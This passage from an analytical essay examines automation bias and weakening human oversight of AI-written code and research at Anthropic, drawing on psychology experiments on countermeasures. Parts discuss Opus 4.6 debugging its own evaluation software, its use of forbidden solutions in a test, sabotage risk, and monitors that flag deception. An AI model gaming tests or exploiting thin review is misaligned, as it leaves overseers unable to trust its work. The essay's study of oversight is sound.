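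Lange warned about this attitude, in which a system's good record leads users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. It is the clearest description of deference in the study, but it does not show that the engineer ever accepted a wrong result, and following a navigation app is usually sensible. However, a driver quickly finds out when the app is wrong, while a researcher may never find out that an analysis used the wrong data.

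### Asking the AI to be the expert

Staff disagreed about whether to use Claude inside or outside their own field. Some kept to familiar work, where they could check the output. Others used Claude mainly for peripheral tasks to save time. One engineer did both, telling Claude what to track down on familiar subjects but often asking it "to be the expert" on unfamiliar ones and suggest options to consider and research.

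This fits the finding from the simulated pasteurisation plant that people hand over control when they trust the automation more than themselves. It is not necessarily automation bias, because asking for options to research can be the start of an independent check, and Claude may well know more than a person who is new to the subject. The difficulty comes when the engineer has to choose between the options with little knowledge of her own.

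A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might propose. According to Anthropic, only someone with experience and judgment could have recognised the problem. In this one anecdote, domain expertise prevented a commission error. A colleague from another team who relied on Claude for security expertise might have accepted the solution.

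Such situations are probably common, because Claude lets people take on work they would once have left to specialists. Staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, and many said they had completed tasks outside their expertise. One backend engineer used Claude to build a complex user interface. When the company's designers were impressed, the engineer told them that Claude had done it.

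An interface is fairly safe to build this way, since a designer can try it and see whether it works. Data visualisations are harder to judge, because a chart can look correct even if a faulty join has duplicated half of the rows behind it. The Alignment & Safety team was among the heaviest users of Claude Code for front-end development, often to create charts of its data. A researcher who knows her subject but not the plotting code may check only how the chart looks.

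### The paradox of supervision

People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills by using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators in 1983. One Anthropic employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely for important tasks than about losing the ability to do the work alone.

Several staff explained how the loss might happen. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but learns how the system works along the way. If Claude takes them straight to the fault, they learn less. A senior engineer mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned to judge by programming without AI. This engineer thought that someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep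 learning and not accept the output blindly.

Others were less concerned. One admitted to losing skill as a software engineer but thought it would return if necessary. Another said only less important skills, such as making charts, had faded. Some staff solved problems without Claude to stay in practice.

None of this measures skill. An engineer who can no longer spot a certain kind of bug will not notice the ones she misses, so she may sincerely report that her important skills are intact. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is better evidence that the worry is justified. Programmers who had an assistant learned less about a new library, although the experiment did not test whether people lose skills they already have.

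Some staff also took fewer questions to colleagues. One estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer said junior staff came for help less often. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their team worked together. When people ask each other less, a team may lose an informal check. For example, a colleague who hears about an experiment over lunch might point out that the model can read the test's file name.

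### Fewer messages and longer runs

The transcripts show how work with Claude Code changed over six months.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human turns (messages from the user) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Staff gave Claude harder tasks and stepped in less often. Anthropic takes this to mean that Claude needed less oversight. That is plausible, but people may also have written better instructions or paid less attention. The number of messages is also a poor measure of checking, because an engineer can read every line of a change and approve it without typing a word, or tell Claude to continue five times without reading anything.

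Longer runs make each check harder. If every action had a 1% chance of introducing an error, about 10% of ten-action runs would contain one, compared with about 19% of 21-action runs. The error rate per action would have to fall by about half for the longer runs to carry the same risk as the shorter ones. An early mistake also has more time to affect later steps before anyone checks the work.

### Eight times as much code

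By mid-2026, staff had far more output to supervise. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code became available in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the number of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it still affects how long review takes. Suppose the average engineer merges 300 lines a day and a colleague reviews every change at 400 lines an hour. Each engineer then spends 45 minutes a day reviewing. If everyone merges 2,400 lines, reviewing at the same speed takes six hours. Clearer code would shorten this, but not by a factor of eight. This eightfold rise is as large as the one in the hypothetical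 team described earlier, where more errors got through even though each change had become safer.

Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. This is reassuring in one respect, because changes would not have to wait if reviewers approved everything on sight. But the backlog also puts pressure on reviewers to skim and on managers to let some changes through without human review.

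Some staff described losing track of their own work. One had not written any code for about five months. Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks from internal discussions, so they cannot show how common the experience is. The second remark suggests that failures can reveal gaps in understanding that go unnoticed while everything works.

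In some projects, people can judge the result without reading all the code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who oversaw the project estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fall in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, regardless of how closely the engineer read them, but some of the fixes could still have caused different problems elsewhere.

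In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's trial found that developers overestimated their gains.

### Why staff correct Claude less often

Anthropic cites the falling rate of corrections as evidence that Claude's code is improving. For a year, its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most complex tasks. On open-ended problems, where the engineer is unsure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

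A Claude model counted a session as a success if Claude Code had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. A session with a mistake that both the user and the model missed would therefore count as a success. If staff checked less carefully, they would make fewer corrections, and the success rate could rise even if the code stayed the same.

As a simplified example, suppose that a session fails only if the user notices a mistake, and that six months earlier users noticed every mistake. Mistakes would then have occurred in 74% of sessions at that time. Each row of the table gives a different scenario for May 2026 that would produce the same 76% success rate.

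| Sessions with a mistake | Share of those mistakes that users notice | Sessions corrected | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 100% | 24% | 76% |
| 48% | 50% | 24% | 76% |
| 74% | 32% | 24% | 76% |

The last row, in which Claude has not improved at all, is very hard to believe. Other evidence of improvement does not depend on whether users notice mistakes. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

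The second row is harder to dismiss, because Claude could have improved greatly while staff also became less likely to notice its remaining mistakes, particularly those that don't make a program crash. Anthropic could test this by having specialists re-examine a random sample of sessions that nobody corrected. Without that comparison, the falling correction rate is good evidence that the code has improved, but it provides almost no evidence of how carefully people check it.

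Staff opinion on code quality has the same weakness, because people who read less of the code have less basis for judging it. Many at Anthropic believe Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not everyone agrees.

### An AI reviewer and the bugs it misses

Claude reviews proposed code changes at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users.

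This is a substantial benefit, because the company's existing safeguards had missed every one of those bugs. For the same reason, the reviewer might catch more than a third of ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. It says the engineers who wrote the code are among the best in the world at building such systems, so even experts made these mistakes. But their mistakes are evidence of automation bias only if they were relying on an AI system at the time.

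The AI reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs. If people read less carefully because an AI has already approved a change, some of the benefit disappears. Suppose 100 changes each contain a bug and human reviewers catch 80. An AI reviewer that catches a third of the remaining 20 leaves about 13. If the human reviewers relax and catch only 70, the AI catches 10 of the remaining 30, and 20 bugs get through, as many as before the company had the AI reviewer. This is a pessimistic case, since the ten extra bugs that people miss are probably easier for the AI to find than the original 20.

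A decline from 80 to 70 would be hard to notice in daily work. To detect it, Anthropic could run an experiment like Skitka's simulated flights and compare reviewers who see an AI approval with reviewers who don't.

### Comparing the next step in an investigation

Researchers also have to decide what to try next, and those decisions are harder to verify than code. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that delayed the investigation. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the proposed one was better.

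The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so these figures do not mean that the models have better judgment than the researchers. For another 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

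The two results give a rough idea of when a researcher should let the model decide. Suppose every decision resembles one of the two sets, and the best model's step is better 64% of the time for detours and 20% of the time for the other set. The model's step would then be better more than half the time only if detours made up more than about 68% of all decisions. Detours are presumably less common than that, so always following the model would usually make an investigation worse.

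A researcher could do better by following the model only when she is about to take a detour, but she does not know at the time that it is a detour. Anthropic could identify the detours only because it knew how the sessions ended. A disagreement with the model might still be a useful prompt to reconsider, just as a disagreement between a doctor and an AI can justify a further test.

The researchers in these sessions never saw the alternative suggestions, so the comparison does not measure deference. The comparison also used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, which might share its preferences. The second set of moments tested for that bias, and the low score there suggests the judge did not simply favour AI suggestions.

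People remain important even when agents design every experiment. Anthropic describes a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a researcher who deferred to the 97% alone would have expected too much from the method.

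### A model that helped debug its own tests

In February 2026, Anthropic relied on Claude Opus 4.6 for work that affected the model's own assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 sets out the tests behind the model's release. In a short passage on evaluation integrity, the company discloses that it used the model extensively to debug the evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

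This infrastructure is the software that runs the tests and records the scores, so a mistake in it can change the conclusion. For example, if a scoring program counted a crashed run as free of dangerous behaviour, the model would look safer than it was. An engineer in a hurry might accept the program because it had stopped producing error messages.

The conditions resemble those in which Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency, with urgent work and a system that is usually right. But Anthropic documents only that staff relied on the model, not whether they read all of its changes, understood them, or repeated the tests with independent code. It warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", but does not say that this has already happened. The company also does not report that anyone accepted a wrong result, so the case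 is not a documented commission error.

Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals. This reasoning addresses deliberate sabotage but not the unintentional mistakes that concern Bowkis and colleagues. It may also be partly circular, if some of the evidence about the model's goals came from software that the model had helped to debug. Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also examined the model, so the argument depends less on Anthropic's own infrastructure.

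AI can also find mistakes in evaluations. For the same release, Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across its tests of AI research ability. This analysis found grading failures and other problems, and showed that Opus 4.6 had used explicitly forbidden solutions in two parts of one test. A person reading transcripts had found the same kind of violation by the previous model. Anthropic plans to use Claude more for this work. If people read fewer transcripts as a result, the company will have fewer chances to learn which problems Claude overlooks.

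### A capability judgment based on 16 people

Opus 4.6 scored above nearly all of the thresholds on the automated tests, so the results could no longer show that the model was incapable of automating AI research. Anthropic instead based its judgment of the model's ability mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development as very low.

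The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given improvements to its tools and the software around it. Anthropic reported that 11 people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. The company then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already possible". Some of their answers had seemed inconsistent, because they also doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

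METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this survey's answer options. The most cautious answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. All 16 people would have chosen it even if they had each thought the chance was 30%, which is far from very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

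Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a more capable model. If two of the other 11 had misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only lower the number of worrying answers. METR considered this a minor problem. It had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic strongly pressured anyone.

The wording may have encouraged low estimates too. Anthropic told staff in the survey that their answers would help decide whether to rule out the threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, given the results of its productivity trial, or that they can predict what a model they had barely used might do with better tools. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and none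 had answered yes, as many as 17% of all staff could plausibly have thought the answer was yes.

The final count was also wrong. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five people contacted had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to clarify this in a revised report and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, a word missing from the report. METR therefore dropped both objections from the updated version of its review.

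METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for other reasons. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research, and nobody had credibly reported such automation during months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, so METR was not fully independent, but the company made no redactions.

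This case matters for deference because an organisation has to know how capable its models are to decide how much of their work to check. When the tests become too easy, experts' impressions are a weak substitute, particularly if the experts know which answer would be convenient. The case is not an example of automation bias, because nobody in it accepted an AI's output. If the survey was biased, it led experts to underrate the model.

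Anthropic has since added a test with known answers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company's best internal model scored 62.8% on a set that excludes problems Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. The 85% threshold is still a judgment, but the score does not depend on what staff believe about the model.

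### Who reviews the code now

In its February report, Anthropic also estimates the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work or make innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The estimate depends partly on human review. Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, depending on the models' goals and how well the company monitored them.

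Anthropic seems to have moved towards the second situation. The blogger thezvi says the August report describes a system that reviews code changes with Claude Opus 4.8, and infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. This inference is not Anthropic's own statement. It may be right, but people could still review many of the changes even if the AI reviews every one.

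Each week, researchers at the company also read about 50 records of agents' work that automated monitors have flagged as suspicious. The researchers are looking for misbehaviour such as deception or sabotage, so the figure does not measure how many ordinary code changes or analyses anyone reads. An honest mistake in an experiment would probably not be flagged.

Other lapses at the company are easy to mistake for automation bias. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes one to a configuration mistake, in which a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters and the logging of what they flagged. A later review found 1,197 transcripts with a high risk of harmful biological content. Calling the lapse an omission error would require evidence that someone noticed the absence of warnings and took it to mean that nothing was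 wrong.

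## Tests of ways to reduce uncritical acceptance

Psychologists have tested several ways to make people check automated output more carefully, mostly on students and online workers. Some of these methods try to make people care more about errors, while others make errors easier to find. An AI developer can also have another machine do part of the checking, which works very well for mathematical proofs but much less well for most other research.

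### Holding people accountable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that holding students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots. The pilots may already have felt about as responsible as an experiment could make them feel.

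A later experiment gave 52 undergraduates an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more mistakes, but *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which emphasising users' responsibility for the final decision did not help. Users did benefit from seeing ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score, which gave them something to check.

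Accountability is easy to introduce, but its effect depends on what managers measure. If a manager counts how many experiments each researcher finishes, the researcher is accountable for speed, and careful checking makes her look worse. Accountability can also lead to underreliance, if people reject sound output because nobody will blame them for being cautious.

### Warnings and practice with failures

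In the experiment with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka and co-workers also compared three kinds of training. They told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions and the other two groups that they must. They also explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, to one of the groups that had to verify.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
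| Told they could verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| Told they must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. It took little time and prevented about a third of the commission errors, but it did not reduce omission errors. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which had no effect on either kind of error. This suggests that a standard warning under each AI-written report would do little.

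People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All the students were told that the aid could fail. For half of them, it missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before its first failure.

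| Students who made an error | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The effect on the first missed fault was very large, although the percentages represent about eight of ten students and two of eleven. The group that received only a warning did almost as well on the second missed fault, so they seem to have learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Learning this in training is better because a missed fault there does no harm.

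Experiencing missed alarms did not protect the students from a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, Manzey and co-workers exposed students to wrong diagnoses instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm had sounded. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. A researcher who has seen an AI agent's code crash may therefore become more careful about crashes but not about the agent's conclusions.

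Most students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings they needed, but a fifth had looked at every one and still followed the aid. Those students needed to interpret the readings differently, and more checking would not have helped them.

The best evidence on training professionals to use language models is less encouraging. Errors in ChatGPT's advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20-hour course. It is unclear whether they had practised on cases where the model was wrong, the part of training that seems to matter most in the simulator experiments.

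### Answering before accepting the AI's answer

Another approach is to add cognitive forcing functions, which are software features that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online workers. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer to appear, and some had to click to see it. Others saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

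The task was to make a pictured meal healthier by replacing the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. The AI was correct about three-quarters of the time. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI answer shown immediately | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
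| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting.

The forcing functions did not improve overall accuracy, which suggests that they also made people reject some good advice. A quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered about 72% of questions correctly if they saw its answer immediately and about 67% with a forcing function. If those rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, the forcing function would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. It could still be worthwhile for someone whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

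People found the system more complex when it included a forcing function. Across all the designs, people who liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its review software based on staff preference might therefore pick a version that makes errors harder to catch.

A researcher can easily answer before seeing the AI's answer when the task is to pick an ingredient, but she cannot repeat a week of an agent's work before reading its report. She could instead write down what she expects. In the example of the faulty join, she could note in seconds that the final table should have 10,000 rows, and comparing that number with the actual 16,000 would expose the mistake.

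### When explanations help

In practice, an AI's explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, even though knowing the reasons for an answer should help them judge it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had online workers judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people worked under each condition. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words supporting the AI's answer, scored about the same, 88%.

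That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person were not significantly better. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

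The highlighted words did little to make checking easier, because people still had to read a review to know whether it was positive. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, chose a task in which an explanation could save a lot of work. Online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some workers also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so these workers could check the answer by following the line.

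In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. It made no clear difference in the smaller ones. In a second experiment, people got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it on the maze themselves. The written directions were no better than no explanation. In a small third experiment, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong answer.

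These results fit the rule that a check is worthwhile when its expected benefit outweighs the effort it takes. The drawn path reduced the effort of checking and made errors easier to find. In a fourth experiment, Vasconcelos et al. raised the benefit by increasing the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents. This reduced overreliance, but the drawn path had a larger estimated effect.

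A page of fluent reasoning from an AI agent resembles the written directions in the maze experiments, because the reader has to work out how each sentence relates to the data. A report that links every number to the code and raw records behind it is closer to the drawn path. However, the drawn paths always showed the AI's actual mistake, whereas an agent's explanation can leave its mistake out. If an agent fails to detect that a file name gives away the purpose of a test, its explanation will not mention the file name, however clear the writing is.

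### Planting known errors

Airport luggage screening has a similar problem. Weapons are so rare that a screener might never see one, so the X-ray software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. The software then shows the screener whether she caught it.

Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In 2007, Wolfe and others reported that several attempts to fix this had failed, but that after a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, people kept finding more of the rare ones.

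A 2013 study by Wolfe and others found a similar pattern in 125 newly trained airport screeners. They detected a larger share of targets when targets were common, and did better with rare targets after a burst of common ones than before it. All the screeners went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Because the screeners were new, the study cannot show whether the method works on people with years of experience.

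The volunteers missed rare targets mainly because they became less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see it. Planting targets makes them more willing again, which also causes more false alarms. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 AI-written analyses, ten of which are wrong. She catches seven and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones, or about 30. If planted errors made her more suspicious but no better at telling good analyses from bad ones, she could catch about nine of the ten but would wrongly flag about 175. If each false alarm took an hour to check, each extra error caught would take more than 60 hours. That is too long for exploratory charts but could be worthwhile for a safety assessment.

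Planted errors also let an organisation measure how well its reviewers catch errors, which few other methods can do. A reviewer who finds 30 of 50 planted errors probably catches between 45% and 74% of errors of that kind. If she finds six of ten, the range is 26% to 88%, so a few tests per person give only a rough estimate. Teams could learn faster by pooling the results of several reviewers.

If engineers plant the mistakes a person would make, they will learn how well reviewers catch human mistakes rather than mistakes agents make. It would be better to reuse errors that agents made and that someone found only by luck. The software would also need to remove each planted error as soon as the reviewer approved or rejected the work, because a forgotten one could corrupt a real result.

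### When the checker is another AI

An AI reviewer can defer to another tool much as a person does, even though it does not get tired or bored. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested this on language models that look for security flaws in code. Companies often give such models the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

Liu and Gao took pairs of functions from real software, each consisting of a flawed version and the version in which developers had fixed the flaw. They gave the models notes from an analyser and sometimes falsified them, either by listing a missing safety check as present in the flawed code (a false assurance) or by listing the check as missing from the fixed code (a false alarm). The table shows how often one model, deepseek-chat, reached the right verdict.

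| | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code (false assurance) | 75% | 64% |
| Fixed code (false alarm) | 67% | 79% |

False alarms improved the model's accuracy, apparently because it looked for the check that was reported missing and found it. A false assurance gave it a reason to look elsewhere. In its answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Similarly, radiologists stopped searching for a tumour when they saw no mark from a computer tool.

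Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. In four of them, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations in the study. One model that called almost everything flawed was barely affected by either, so a model can resist false assurances without being a good judge.

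When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each note on its own, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could find most of the errors but usually did not check for them when auditing the whole function.

Instructions did not reliably stop the model from accepting false assurances. One rewording, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy on flawed code from 64% to 82%. On new code, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Having the model reach its own verdict before it saw the notes, the equivalent of a forcing function, also did little against false assurances.

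A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, then audited the function using a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 pairs the model had not seen, this raised accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. The checking step doubled the number of calls to the model. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

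The experiment used short, isolated functions and assurances that a careful reader could refute, so it does not measure how often models are misled in practice. But it shows why adding reviewers can add less protection than it seems to. If an engineer trusts an AI reviewer, such as the one that examines code changes at Anthropic, and that reviewer trusts an analyser, a single false assurance can pass through all three.

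### Judging research ideas

An AI model's judgment about whether a piece of research is worth doing is harder to verify than a security flaw, which is visible in the code. Researchers can mainly compare the judgment with the opinions of experts, who may disagree with each other.

Suppose a research group asks a model which proposal is better in each of 100 pairs, and the model agrees with the experts on 60. Guessing would give about 50, and with so few pairs the model's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If the group tried several models and kept the one with the highest score, that score would also be a little too high.

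If the group then used this model to screen proposals, it would learn little, and its staff might still assume that someone had checked the approved ideas.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much better machine checker in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If an AI produced a 17-million-line proof of an important theorem in Lean, mathematicians could accept it without reading it. Reading it would take one person almost a century, at a minute per line and eight hours a day.

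A proof in Lean is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A fairly small program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the whole proof if one is invalid. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI found the proof, how confident they were, or how plausible the steps look.

Mathematicians who accept a theorem in this way are deferring, but they are not showing automation bias, because they do not need to trust the AI's track record or its explanation. In terms of the earlier rule, the kernel finds almost every error in the reasoning (d is close to 1), and the check takes computer time instead of human time (c is small). Even an AI that tried to deceive them would have to get an invalid step past the kernel.

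People still have to check what the proof proves. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a claim about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The claim is that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every number at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. In Lean, this takes about one line, plus the definitions it depends on. Someone has to read the line and the definitions and confirm that they mean what mathematicians intend.

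A small error in the formal statement could make the result worthless. For example, if the statement covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1, where the zeta function has no zeros, it would be true but trivial, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. Reviewers also have to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list, and that the kernel itself has no bug. A second, independently written checker helps catch kernel bugs. All this is still far less work than reading the proof, and experts in number theory are well placed to check the statement, which is the most important part.

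Most research at an AI developer has no such checker. A claim that a new model does not scheme is about how the model will behave in the world, so it does not follow logically from agreed rules. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification measures honesty. In the scheming example, the test might have met its specification even though the file name was not neutral, because nobody had thought to require a neutral one.

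Researchers can still make parts of an analysis easier to verify. They can have the program stop if a join changes the number of rows, or require the agent to reproduce a known result before it reports a new one. Scientists rarely mention such automatic checks in accounts of their AI-assisted work, though the checks take little effort to run once written. The checks catch only mistakes that someone anticipated, so the researcher still has to decide what could go wrong.
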